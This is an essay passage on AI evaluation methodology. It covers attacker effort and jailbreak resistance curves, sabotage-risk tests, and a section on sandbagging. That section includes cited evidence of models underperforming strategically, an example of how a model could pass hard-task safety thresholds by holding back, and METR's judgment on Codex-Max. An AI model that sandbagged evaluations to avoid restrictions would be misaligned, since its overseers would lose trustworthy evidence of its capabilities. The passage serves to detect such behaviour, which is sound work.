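Attacker effort does badly on the first two of the four questions about hardness measures. Evaluators can't know how much effort a request takes until someone has attacked a model with it. The effort also depends on the models being compared, because the same request may take one attempt on one model and 100 on another. Evaluators could average the effort over a fixed set of other models, but the average would reflect the weaknesses of those models.

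Effort does better on the other two questions. The chance that a model has not yet given a harmful answer cannot rise as effort grows, because a later attempt cannot undo an earlier success. Effort can also separate models whose safeguards fail in different ways. Suppose model C gives a harmful answer on 1% of attempts at any request, independently each time. Model D gives a harmful answer on the first attempt for 5% of requests and never gives one for the rest.

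| Attempts per request | Requests C has answered | Requests D has answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 5% |

C is safer against casual users but D is safer against persistent ones, so their ranking reverses as attacker effort increases. An evaluator who tries each request once would see only C's advantage. Attacker effort therefore works better as the horizontal axis of a resistance curve than as a label for sorting requests. Evaluators can report how many requests succeed after one attempt, ten attempts or ten hours of expert work.

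The number of hours depends on the attackers' skill and the techniques they know. It can drop suddenly because others can copy in minutes a universal jailbreak that may have taken a day to find. The measure is even less informative for open-weight models because, as AISI points out, anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

Attacker effort also doesn't measure the risk that a model will misbehave without an attacker, for instance by sabotaging the work it is given. To assess this risk, Google tests models for stealth and for situational awareness, which is how well a model understands its own circumstances. Google argues that a model would need both abilities to cause severe harm through sabotage. Gemini 3 Pro solved 1 of 4 stealth tests and 3 of 11 situational awareness tests. Evaluators can sort these tests by hardness because the tests measure a capability. A low score is reassuring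 evidence that the model can't cause such harm, but evaluators couldn't tell from a high score whether the model would use its abilities this way.

### Failing on purpose

All of this assumes that a model does its best on the test. A solver runs the same search whether or not it is being scored, and its programmer would gain nothing in a contest by making it hold back. But a language model may be able to tell from its instructions that it is being tested, and its training or its developer may have given it a reason to score low, such as avoiding restrictions. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites experiments in which leading models, when told to, did badly on dangerous subjects while maintaining their general performance. It also cites evidence that some models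 have underperformed strategically without being told to.

Thresholds on a small hard group are especially vulnerable to this. In the invented example, model B could solve 3 hard tasks instead of 10 and appear safe, while its average would fall only from 60% to 53%.

Accuracy by difficulty can suggest that a model is underperforming on purpose, but it can't prove it. It is suspicious if a model fails easy questions but passes harder ones of the same kind, or does badly only on dangerous subjects. But a model that held back evenly would look like a weaker model. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested an idea from clinical psychology, where a patient who scores well below chance on a multiple-choice test must know the answers to avoid them. Small models told to underperform did not score well below chance, but favoured certain answer positions instead.

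METR therefore relied on several kinds of evidence to judge whether Codex-Max was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The model's results fitted earlier trends and other benchmarks, and METR found no sign of sandbagging in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also gave assurances about how it had trained the model, but METR did not verify them. METR thought sandbagging unlikely but called its own evidence weak.

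Most odd profiles probably have innocent causes, and the hardness labels are the first thing to check. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 school science questions, using 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of worked examples. Question difficulty measured with a single combination had a reliability of at most 0.65, where 1 is perfect. Averaging over all 32 combinations gave a reliability of at least 0.85 for every model that scored above chance. An evaluator who sorts questions after one run will therefore put many of them in the wrong group.

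Questions that are easy for people can also be hard for models for reasons unrelated to motive. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used word puzzles in which more than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", while the models missed them more than 92% of the time. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found a similar mismatch in marking, where the short answers that human markers disagreed on were not reliably the ones that language models marked badly.

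Accuracy can even rise with difficulty by accident. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a small DeepSeek model scored 4.5% on low-difficulty problems in Swahili and 35.7% on medium ones. It mostly reasoned in Swahili on the low-difficulty problems but almost never did on the medium ones. It probably did better on the medium problems because it had switched to a language it handled well. Someone who saw only the scores might have suspected the model of failing the easier problems on purpose.

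Comparing several models helps separate these explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both did better on Irregular's Hard challenges than on its Medium ones, which points to a fault in the difficulty bands rather than a quirk of one model. If only one model dipped, and only on a dangerous subject, evaluators would have more reason to investigate. They would still need to check whether its developer had left that subject out of training, as the essay on METR's plot suggested Anthropic may have done with cybersecurity for Opus 4.5.
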